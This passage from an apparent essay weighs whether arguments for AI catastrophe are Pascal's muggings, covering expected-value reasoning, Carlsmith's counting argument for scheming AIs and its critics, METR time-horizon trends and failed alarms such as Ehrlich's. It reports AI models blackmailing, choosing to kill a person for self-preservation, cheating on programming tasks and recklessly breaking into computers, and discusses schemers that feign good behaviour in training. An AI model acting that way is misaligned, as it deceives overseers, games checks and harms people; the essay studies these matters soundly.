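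The contributor admits that this is speculation. The difference would be relevant only where nobody gains from exaggerating. A charity seeking donations or a company seeking investors can choose its numbers. On another forum, somebody reversed the parody, imagining a stranger who stops the chief executive of Microsoft in an alley and offers, for 140 billion dollars, to create God and let the executive be God's boss.

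### Ordinary probabilities

The usual reply to the parody is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people hear of a large payoff and call the argument Pascal's wager without checking whether the probability is small. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next ten years. They said 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a minuscule probability and justified the work by the vast number of future people who might depend on it.

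Brennan's own figure is about 1 per cent, roughly the share of Americans in prison or of people with schizophrenia. People reason about chances of that size all the time. Brennan also notes that engineers who work on malaria vaccines or electric aeroplanes do not give a 1 per cent chance that their product will kill everyone.

People even take precautions against much smaller risks. One forum post proposes calling a risk Pascalian only if it is below one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the chance that an engine failure will bring down a particular airliner is below one in a million. Yet pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of such a collision is perhaps one in a million per century or less. Few people think the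 pilots or astronomers are being fooled.

If Brennan's respondents are even roughly right, this reply answers critics who say that AI catastrophe itself is too improbable to think about, but not those who doubt that anyone can do much about it.

### God's coin

In April 2026 a post on two internet forums argued that both sides had been discussing the wrong probability. In its example, God will toss a coin at the end of time, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do so is absurdly small, but he replies that the number of people whose fate depends on the coin is more than large enough to make up for it.

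Suppose a stranger demands your wallet to help save everyone from hell. You object that this is a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance that everyone goes to hell is 50 per cent. That is an ordinary probability, but nobody should hand over a wallet because of it, since the wallet would hardly change the chance of hell.

The calculation should use the difference that an action makes:

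> expected benefit = (probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) × what is at stake

For the stranger's offer, the bracket contains 50 per cent minus a figure that is almost exactly 50 per cent. The difference would be just as small if the chance of hell started at 1 per cent. So a high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't by itself show that any particular person should work on it. Critics of the parody who only quote a survey still need to show how much one person's work would reduce the danger.

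The post then argues that one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough anyway, because nothing is settled yet and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak support. If each person in a chain of four had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message would reach the president once in 100 million attempts, and the president might ignore it. The odds are better for someone who works in the president's office.

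One reader replied that the stranger's mistake is rarer than the post suggests, because people who cite a high risk are typically talking about what society or a government should do. Their argument then leaves out only the premise that governments can reduce the risk if it is high. The person who wrote the post agreed that this premise is safe enough to leave unstated. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent and a law on testing would cut it by a tenth. The law would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which, with 8 billion lives at stake, would save an expected 40 million lives. Critics may doubt that the law would work or say that it costs too much, but half a percentage point is far larger than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion.

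Another reader changed the story so that a vast number of people are each asked for a wallet, and together the wallets are certain to turn the coin. If each person refuses because one wallet makes so little difference, they keep their wallets but everyone goes to hell. A rule that requires each of them to refuse must be bad, at least when they can act together.

### Three calculations

Numbers for the AI case, for the kind of appeal that people rightly distrust, and for an ordinary vote help show what the mugger's argument lacks.

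| Case | Chance of making the difference | At stake | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person works on AI safety | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion lives | 8,000 lives |
| An appeal to the very distant future | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ lives | 10²⁰ lives |
| One person votes | 1 in 10 million | £100 for each of 10 million people | £100 |

The figure for AI safety would be right if 10,000 equally useful people were working on it and together lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Nobody knows whether they lower it that much. But even if one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is a thousand times smaller than the figure, the expected value is still eight lives saved. That would be a good result for most careers, though a job in malaria prevention might then be better.

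The appeal to the distant future has by far the largest expected value, equal to saving 10²⁰ lives for certain. It is also the least believable, because its conclusion depends on a made-up probability. Nobody has any experience that could distinguish a chance of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁵, yet the expected value falls to 10 billion lives at 10⁻³⁰ and to a hundred-thousandth of a life at 10⁻⁴⁵.

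A tiny probability is not a reason for suspicion when good evidence supports it. A single vote is less likely to make the difference than the person in AI safety, yet hardly anyone thinks that a voter has been mugged. The chance of casting the deciding vote is very roughly one in the number of voters, and a few times higher if the contest is close. Past results and opinion polls support such estimates. In an election ten times larger, the chance would be ten times smaller, but ten times as many people would benefit, so the expected value would stay at £100. As one commenter pointed out, it doesn't seem to matter how large the election gets.

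Some people object to the comparison with voting because democracy needs most people to vote, so they say every voter helps keep the system going whether or not the result is close. This is a further benefit of voting, and AI safety has nothing exactly like it. But pilots and building inspectors also spend their careers guarding against disasters, even though one person's diligence will almost certainly never be the deciding factor in preventing one.

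A more serious difference is that safety work might do harm. The stranger in the alley will either turn the coin or do nothing, whereas research that makes an AI system easier to control may also make it easier to sell, and so hasten the arrival of more dangerous systems. People in the field accuse one another of running projects that raise the risk. Suppose a researcher has a 2 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1.5 in a million chance of causing one. The net benefit is then 0.5 in a million, which reduces the expected number of lives saved from 16,000 to 4,000. If the two chances were swapped, it would be better not to do the research.

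Voters have this problem as well. Someone who is only 60 per cent sure which party is better should expect a benefit of £20 from voting, because the 40 per cent chance of doing harm cancels most of the £100. The problem is also a version of Manson's objection, but here people can investigate whether a given kind of research has so far made AI systems safer or just more popular, whereas they have no record of the perverse master's past actions to check.

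### A mugger who has read the literature

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour moves the story to a present-day pub, where a descendant of Pascal is having a drink. The new mugger carries printouts of academic work on existential risk and has no magical powers.

According to the printouts, the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, and ten quadrillion people could live on it in that time. The mugger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The only possible vaccine comes from a brewery that is £2 behind with its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the mugger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. The whole story then has a probability of one in a quadrillion, and with ten quadrillion lives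 at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that even if humanity survives the plague, it has a 99 per cent chance of going extinct later. He therefore divides the benefit by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days, although Balfour's mugger makes it only 200. Either benefit is worth more than a pint, so Pascal gives in.

The mugger then tells Pascal that he will never be free of such calculations, because everything he does has some minute chance of destroying humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent a story about the other shop too, in which its bright orange packaging puts some future leader in a bad temper. Surely, he says, these possibilities cancel out, so he can shop where he likes. The mugger replies that they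 are unlikely to cancel exactly, and with so much at stake, the smallest difference will outweigh the price of the groceries.

Pascal gives up too soon. One risk may well be larger than the other without his having any idea which, and if he has no reason to favour either, he should assign them equal probabilities. But after a little thought he will probably find one story slightly more plausible. If he then drives across town because of the packaging, his method is flawed. Balfour's dialogue is more damaging than Bostrom's to anyone who multiplies tiny chances by the whole human future, because its figures for the lives at stake come from respectable estimates. It does less damage to the case for a law that would lower the risk by half a percentage point. That case would be strong even if nobody counted the unborn.

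### Pulling the estimate down

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that when little evidence supports an estimate of an action's expected value, people should adjust it using what they already knew about how much good such actions usually do. The weaker the evidence, the closer the adjusted estimate should be to that prior expectation.

His approach can explain why a larger promise sometimes deserves less attention. Suppose that the good done by most projects follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Somebody estimates that a new project will do X units of good, but the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also X. The usual formula for combining this estimate with the bell curve gives an adjusted estimate of X ÷ (1 + X²). For a claim of one unit, the adjusted estimate is half a unit. For a claim of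 10 units it is about a tenth of a unit, and for 1,000 it is about a thousandth, so the mugger becomes less persuasive as he promises more.

The adjustment is large in large part because the bell curve makes enormous successes practically impossible from the start. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the rest, as the eradication of smallpox did, the prior should allow for them, and the adjustment will be smaller. A prior based on ordinary charities may also be wrong for a project that aims to prevent human extinction.

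Brennan gives a related reason for caution, known as the optimizer's curse. A person who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and rougher estimates lead to larger disappointments. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022), a friend advises Bostrom's Pascal to allow for his own mistakes about expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

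### Ignoring tiny chances altogether

People can divide a risk into parts as small as they like, so a rule that treats every probability below some threshold as zero, though simpler, can lead them to ignore risks that add up. On one rough estimate, a person who crosses a road in Britain without looking has about an eight in a million chance of being hurt. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and over fifty years of crossing one road a day would have about a 14 per cent chance of injury.

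Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that every general policy on long shots has unwelcome results. They imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. He may exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile because it offers ten times as much life and only slightly lowers his chance of getting it. After 50,000 exchanges, his ticket offers an unimaginably long life with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

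A policy that recommends every exchange is called "reckless", and the mugger can easily exploit a person who follows it. A "timid" person at some point refuses to accept a tiny increase in risk, even for a reward ten or a million times larger. Timidity also makes distant events relevant in strange ways. If there is an upper limit to how much total value can count, then how much it matters to save a life here may depend on how many happy people lived in other galaxies long ago. Timid people also still recommend some long shots.

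We don't have to solve this paradox before deciding about AI. It arises when probabilities become extremely small and rewards extremely large, whereas a timid person and a reckless one could agree about a law that would cut a 5 per cent risk by a tenth. But the paradox should worry a critic who thinks the mugger has exposed a simple mistake, because every rule that avoids Pascal's absurd conclusion has absurd results in other cases.

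### A large number with nothing behind it

Some sceptics call AI safety a Pascal's mugging for a different reason, which applies whether the estimated risk is 10 per cent or one in a quadrillion. They argue that no AI has ever caused an extinction, so there is no record to check any estimate against, and someone who says 10 per cent has no more to go on than the mugger.

Repeating that 10 per cent is an ordinary probability does not answer this complaint. The mugger could say there was a 10 per cent chance that he was telling the truth, but saying so would not make it true. Where estimates for unprecedented events can come from is a separate question, but the lack of a record makes an estimate uncertain without making the risk small. A sceptic who concludes that the chance is negligible is also estimating without a record.

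Suppose the sceptic is 99 per cent sure that the worried researchers' figures are worthless, in which case the risk is one in a million. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the researchers are right and the risk is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.1, plus a negligible amount, or about one in 1,000. To reach a probability as low as that of the mugger's claim, the sceptic would have to be almost perfectly certain that the researchers know nothing.

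But Bostrom's mugger also appeals to fallibility. "We are all fallible, right?" he says, when Pascal gives him a very low probability. If doubt about one's own judgement is enough to turn a foolish claim into a 1 in 1,000 risk, it should do the same for the mugger's claim about the Seventh Dimension. The sceptic can fairly ask why the researchers deserve a 1 per cent chance of being right when the mugger deserves one in 10 quadrillion. The reply has to cite facts that have no counterpart in the mugger's case, such as companies' efforts to build more capable systems, and tests in which existing systems have already done harm that nobody asked for. These facts make it unreasonable to treat the researchers' warnings like a stranger's talk of magic, although they don't establish a probability of 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent.

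### Which arguments the parody refutes

We can test whether an argument depends on the mugger's reasoning by counting only the 8 billion people alive today. A one in a million chance of preventing extinction still saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while a chance of 10⁻²⁰ saves less than a billionth of a life. If an argument's expected benefit becomes negligible under this test, it needs an enormous number of future people to make up for a probability that nobody can support, and the parody refutes it. Leben's argument also fails if it relies on an infinite loss to outweigh any chance, however small.

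The case for a government policy is easy to distinguish from Pascal's mugging if there is evidence that the danger is real and that the policy would reduce it. An individual's case for acting is harder to judge. A researcher who has found a way to detect deception in AI systems can explain what difference the work might make and how others could check it. A student who has read that the risk is 10 per cent, but has no idea what to do about it, can't yet explain how their case for acting differs from the case for paying the mugger.

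## Parodies of single steps in the case for AI risk

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* that pausing AI development was not enough and that governments should shut it down entirely. His reason was that superhuman AI, built under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone. A satire from the same year extended the shutdown to all technology. As a reply to Yudkowsky, it fails the test of equal premises, because nobody has grounds for thinking that bicycles, for example, would kill everyone. The satire does work against the broader argument that people should stop any technology whose effects nobody can foresee, since that rule would have stopped the bicycle.

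A parody is easier to check when it copies an inference that the argument's defenders have written down. The critic then can't pick the silliest version of what they believe, and readers will notice if they switch to a different argument.

### Corporations as superhuman agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts wrote out the usual case for existential risk from AI to look for gaps in it. She then replaced the AI systems in that argument with corporations.

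| Step | AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any superhuman AI system is likely to pursue goals. | Any corporation is likely to pursue goals. |
| 2 | The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. | The outcomes corporations want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. |
| 3 | If most of these systems have bad goals, they could take control of the future, which will very likely be bad. | If most corporations have bad goals, they could take control of the future, which will very likely be bad. |

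Much of the support for these steps also applies to corporations. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so people will pay for them. Nobody knows how to write down human values precisely, and a goal that differs from them may give a powerful system a reason to control everything. Grace gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Some corporations already come close to having that objective, and a large one can do things that no individual can, such as build an airliner.

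Yet corporations have not destroyed humanity. Grace agrees that the argument identifies real problems with them, but writes that "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly".

One reply is that corporations consist of people. To poison a river, a company would need an employee to open the valve, and that person might refuse or tell a newspaper. The staff and their children also have to drink the water. This limits both how bad a corporation's goals can become and how far it can pursue them, whereas an AI system has no staff who might refuse. The difference is relevant, but it will shrink if companies replace their employees with AI, and human employees have often followed harmful orders.

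Another reply is that corporations are too slow and not clever enough. A company can decide only as fast as its managers can meet, and a new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a program can be copied in minutes. But Grace warns against making too much of individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person might therefore be weaker than a large company. To escape the parody, a defender needs to show that AI systems would together outmatch the governments and companies that would resist them. Millions of fast copies might do so, but step 3 includes no claim about how many there will be.

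Corporations are also less single-minded than the AI in the argument. Grace contrasts a system that takes every opportunity to maximise some quantity with one that only tends to bring a result about. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable much as a good manager would, by making plans and forecasts but not by inventing nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains. A defender who says that AI will be more single-minded than this has to explain why. There are theoretical arguments that an inconsistent agent has some reason to make itself more consistent, but they don't establish whether it would do so, or how quickly.

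The defender can also accept the parody and say that corporations are dangerous. The East India Company, for example, had its own army and ruled much of India. This reply supports the weaker argument that people should restrain both companies and AI, because powerful bodies with poor goals do great harm when unrestrained. It does not support the original conclusion, because even the worst companies have produced nothing like an empty universe.

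Grace allows that there may be good reasons why corporations are less dangerous, but says the original argument should then include them. Millican made the same demand of Anselm's defenders. A repaired argument might predict that AI systems will have goals nobody can inspect, will need no human staff, and will together be more capable than everyone trying to restrain them. The parody would then no longer apply, because corporations don't fit that description, but each added claim would need evidence. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

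### Counting the goals an AI might have

Engineers train a neural network with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers to improve its score on training examples. The score depends on the network's behaviour, and several different goals might produce the same behaviour. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith is especially concerned about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training to help them gain power later. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a "counting argument" for expecting schemers.

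1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can score highly with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, since playing along serves all of them.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument to this strict one, which he does not endorse. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming he knows of.

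Step 2 assumes that playing along would serve the schemer's goal, and Carlsmith questions this too. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually alters his brain to make him better at stacking. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring very different charities. Further training might likewise change the goal a schemer was trying to protect, which would make scheming a poor strategy.

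*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) replies with a parody about overfitting. A network overfits when it gives the right answers to its training examples and the wrong answers to new ones. It must compute a fairly specific function to get the new examples right, but an overfitted network can give almost any answers to them. So more of the networks with high training scores are overfitted than not, and by this reasoning training should produce an overfitted one.

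Even in a small case, the wrong ways to generalize far outnumber the right one. There are 100 ways to add two single digits, with 19 possible answers from 0 to 18. A network that has learned 97 of the sums could answer the other three in 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 ways, only one of which is entirely right. Belrose and Pope describe a real experiment with four-digit numbers, in which the network trained on 992 problems out of 100 million. The number of ways to answer the rest has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get most of the problems wrong. The network still learned to handle problems it had not seen.

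Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by producing some on purpose, rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Their internal numbers were often close to those of good networks, but ordinary training instead produced networks that were 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples.

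The parody passes all three tests against the strict argument. It makes the same inference from "there are more of these" to "training will probably produce one", its premises are at least as well supported, and everyone in the dispute knows that its conclusion is false. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them.

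The rule that gave contradictory answers about the alien starship also gives them in geometry. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a straight line drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If you pick the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. The question has no single answer until somebody specifies how the line is chosen, and a count of possible goals has the same problem until somebody specifies how training selects among them.

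In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins would work and conclude that nature could not have found one by chance. But evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, nor does gradient descent pick networks that way.

### What to count, and how to weigh it

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete lists of answers, when they should have counted the programs that could produce those answers. Suppose some points lie on a straight line, and a computer has room for a program of 100 bits. A rule for the line takes up 20 bits and the other 80 can hold anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. A table that lists every point takes up 70 bits and leaves 30 free, so only 2³⁰ programs contain the table. Programs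 with the rule outnumber programs with the table by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. If we count programs, a network should usually learn the general rule, and the parody's premise that there are more ways to overfit is false.

It is much less clear whether there are also more ways to be a schemer. A schemer's goal could be anything, so it may take few bits to specify, while a helpful goal may take many. But a schemer also has to work out that it is in training and keep up a pretence. If a helpful goal takes 40 extra bits and the pretence takes 25, schemers outnumber the others by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to one. If the numbers are reversed, the others outnumber schemers by the same factor. Nobody has measured either number. Hubinger says he would gladly count over the actual settings of neural networks, but that people do not understand them well enough.

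His reply avoids the parody by making the counting argument depend on what is simple for a network to learn. One participant in a later discussion asked what the counting then adds to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a person can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

In his reply, Carlsmith defends the hazy version. He imagines that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, most people would guess that Bob ate Chinese food. They then learn that he went golfing on an earlier free afternoon, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting the options would have given the wrong guess about that afternoon, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should make anyone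 much less confident that Bob ate Chinese food. Likewise, he thinks it was reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had tried the experiment, and that being wrong about it doesn't make scheming unlikely.

The comparison with Bob is a little too generous to the counting argument. A taste for golf is almost no evidence of a taste in food, whereas overfitting and scheming would both be products of the same training method. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the number of ways something could happen is a good guide to what training produces. She would put the probability of overfitting at 90 per cent if it is a good guide and 50 per cent if it isn't. When she learns that networks generalise rather than overfit, her confidence in the guide falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 17 per cent. The hazy argument then deserves much less weight, though still some.

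Overfitting also differs from scheming in that researchers can catch it with an ordinary test, because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on new examples. A competent schemer would answer those correctly too, and behave differently only when it had a real chance to gain power. Researchers can therefore tell from good test scores that a network has learned to do the task, but not why it does it. The same difference weakens the comparison with proteins, because natural selection removes proteins that don't work, while a schemer would perform well for as long as anyone was checking.

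Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of schemers emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument only removes the support it gave. They also offer other evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it was free. Carlsmith replies that a schemer may be consistent in another sense, since it pursues the same goal throughout. He also points to arguments for scheming that depend on the path training takes, which refuting the counting argument mostly doesn't affect.

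### What training has produced so far

Experiments can reveal more about which goals training favours than counting possible goals can. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted the training levels, such as going for the coin only on levels it had already seen, but the AI learned none of them.

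Larger models have since misbehaved in more worrying ways. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in a scenario Anthropic invented, several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. When Claude models broke into real companies' computers in 2026, Anthropic found that they were recklessly pursuing their assigned task.

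If training picked goals evenly from an enormous range, these systems should have had goals unrelated to their training. Researchers have instead seen cheating and blackmail, which training could explain. Cheating can earn a high score, and many stories people write include characters who threaten others to save themselves. This counts against the strict counting argument, but it is hardly reassuring, because developers wanted neither behavior. It is also weaker evidence about schemers than about other unwanted goals, since a schemer that was good at hiding would not appear in the results.

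### Razor blades and babies

In 2006 *The Economist* plotted the number of blades on a razor, which had risen from one to five in about a century. One curve through the five data points reached fourteen blades in 2100, while another shot up towards infinity within a few years. A more recent joke is about a baby who has doubled in weight in three months. If he keeps this up until he is ten, his weight will double 40 times, from 3.5 kilograms at birth to almost 4 billion tonnes.

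People now tell such jokes about a graph by METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to find the system's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means that the AI has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the AI takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

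The joke about the baby copies the step from "it has been doubling" to "it will go on doubling". We know the conclusion is false because we know how children grow. Someone who had never seen a child could not tell from two weighings whether growth stops at 10 kilograms or 10,000. Similarly, we know that a razor has to fit on a face and that a sixth blade adds little to a shave. The jokes therefore refute the view that a curve is enough for a forecast, but not a forecast for a quantity with no known limit in the range it covers.

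No such limit is known for time horizons. An AI that could do every task in METR's collection would have no finite horizon. The chips, electricity and money used in training can't keep doubling forever, so the trend will eventually slow, but nobody knows whether it will do so before AI can do a month's work or long afterwards. An eventual slowdown doesn't remove the need to prepare for the growth that comes before it, just as the baby's parents need to buy a bigger bed even though they know he will stop growing.

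Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. The joke projects 40 doublings from a single one, while METR had seen about ten by 2025. Forecasts of another two or three doublings are much safer. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too cautious within weeks, when METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

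That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show where its ability ended. A note on the graph in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. This is a limit of the test, just as a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can't show how much heavier a person can be.

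### Where the trend stands in late 2026

Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, and about 131 days since 2023. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little more than seven doublings, which means late 2028 at the faster pace and early 2030 at the slower pace.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the trend by allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

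Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the graph don't always represent equal progress, so part of the early rise may have been easier than it looked.

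*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published in November 2026, also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

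These results suggest a better objection to the trend than the joke about the baby. Companies can train AI intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but progress there may not carry over to choosing a direction for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

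If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay any given horizon by about five doublings, or just under two years at the faster pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that ability in real work is improving more slowly than the graph implies. But it is still improving. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Both sides of this dispute are measuring how fast AI ability grows, and neither has found a limit like the one on a baby's weight.

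### A case made of metaphors?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book consists largely of parables. The chapter on why AI would have alien goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI. Another part of the book is entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

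Yudkowsky and Soares's parables, like ridicule, should be judged by whether an inference remains without them, and one does. They argue that many different goals could make an AI act friendly during training, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if a much more powerful AI pursued them. This is close to the counting argument, and Barnett and colleagues answer it with a parody in which a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share food, including a plan to poison everyone, and one could even say that most of them are not generous. But nobody should believe the coworker is plotting something without specific evidence.

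The parody shows that listing possible motives is not enough to make a sinister one likely. It works less well as a defence of AI, because people trust the coworker after long experience of humans, who rarely poison their colleagues even when they could get away with it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more powerful than people. A closer comparison is an applicant who is kind throughout a job interview. The kindness is evidence, but the interviewer knows that applicants have a reason to be kind whatever they are like at work.

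Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders accept bad behaviour by AI as evidence for it and dismiss good behaviour as pretence. Yudkowsky and Soares list the blackmail and cheating described above as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all distinctly human. That is a fair point about how alien the drives are, but a reader of the essay on an online forum objected that drives need not be alien to be dangerous, since a human with superhuman powers and ordinary selfishness could be a disaster too. Another reader defended theoretical arguments in general by saying that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AI systems. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a theory should also make some predictions about existing systems.

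The essay is stronger when it targets a single premise. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligent AI safe, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They answer the objection that AI may improve slowly with an analogy to unfriendly dragons, which would roast their captors once fully grown, whether they had grown quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at a similar, middling level of power, during which people can notice and correct problems, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

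The example of Microsoft shows that there is a middle ground between harmless and all-powerful, but not that AI will stay there for long or that the faults people correct in the meantime are the ones that would matter later. Keepers could learn a great deal by raising dragons slowly if the young dragons misbehaved openly. If the dragons behaved well until they were strong enough to win, the extra years would help only if the keepers had another way to find out what the dragons wanted.

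## The comparison with overpopulation and other failed alarms

The alien and mugger cases are invented, but critics of AI warnings can also point to real alarms about disasters that didn't happen. They often cite the fear of overpopulation, which led many educated people in the late 1960s to expect mass starvation within a decade or two.

### What Ehrlich predicted

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, declared on its opening page that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The 1971 edition extended the period to the 1980s. According to Retro Report, Ehrlich later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans. He also said he would take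 an even bet that England would not exist in 2000.

Ehrlich's argument began with doubling times. The world's population had taken about 80 years to grow from one billion to two, and at the rate of the late 1960s it would double in 35. He calculated that after 900 years at that rate there would be about 100 people for every square yard of the Earth's surface, land and sea. The calculation resembles the joke about the baby who weighs 4 billion tonnes, but Ehrlich knew the result was absurd and used it to show, correctly, that growth has to stop. It can stop because births fall or because deaths rise, and he expected deaths to rise first.

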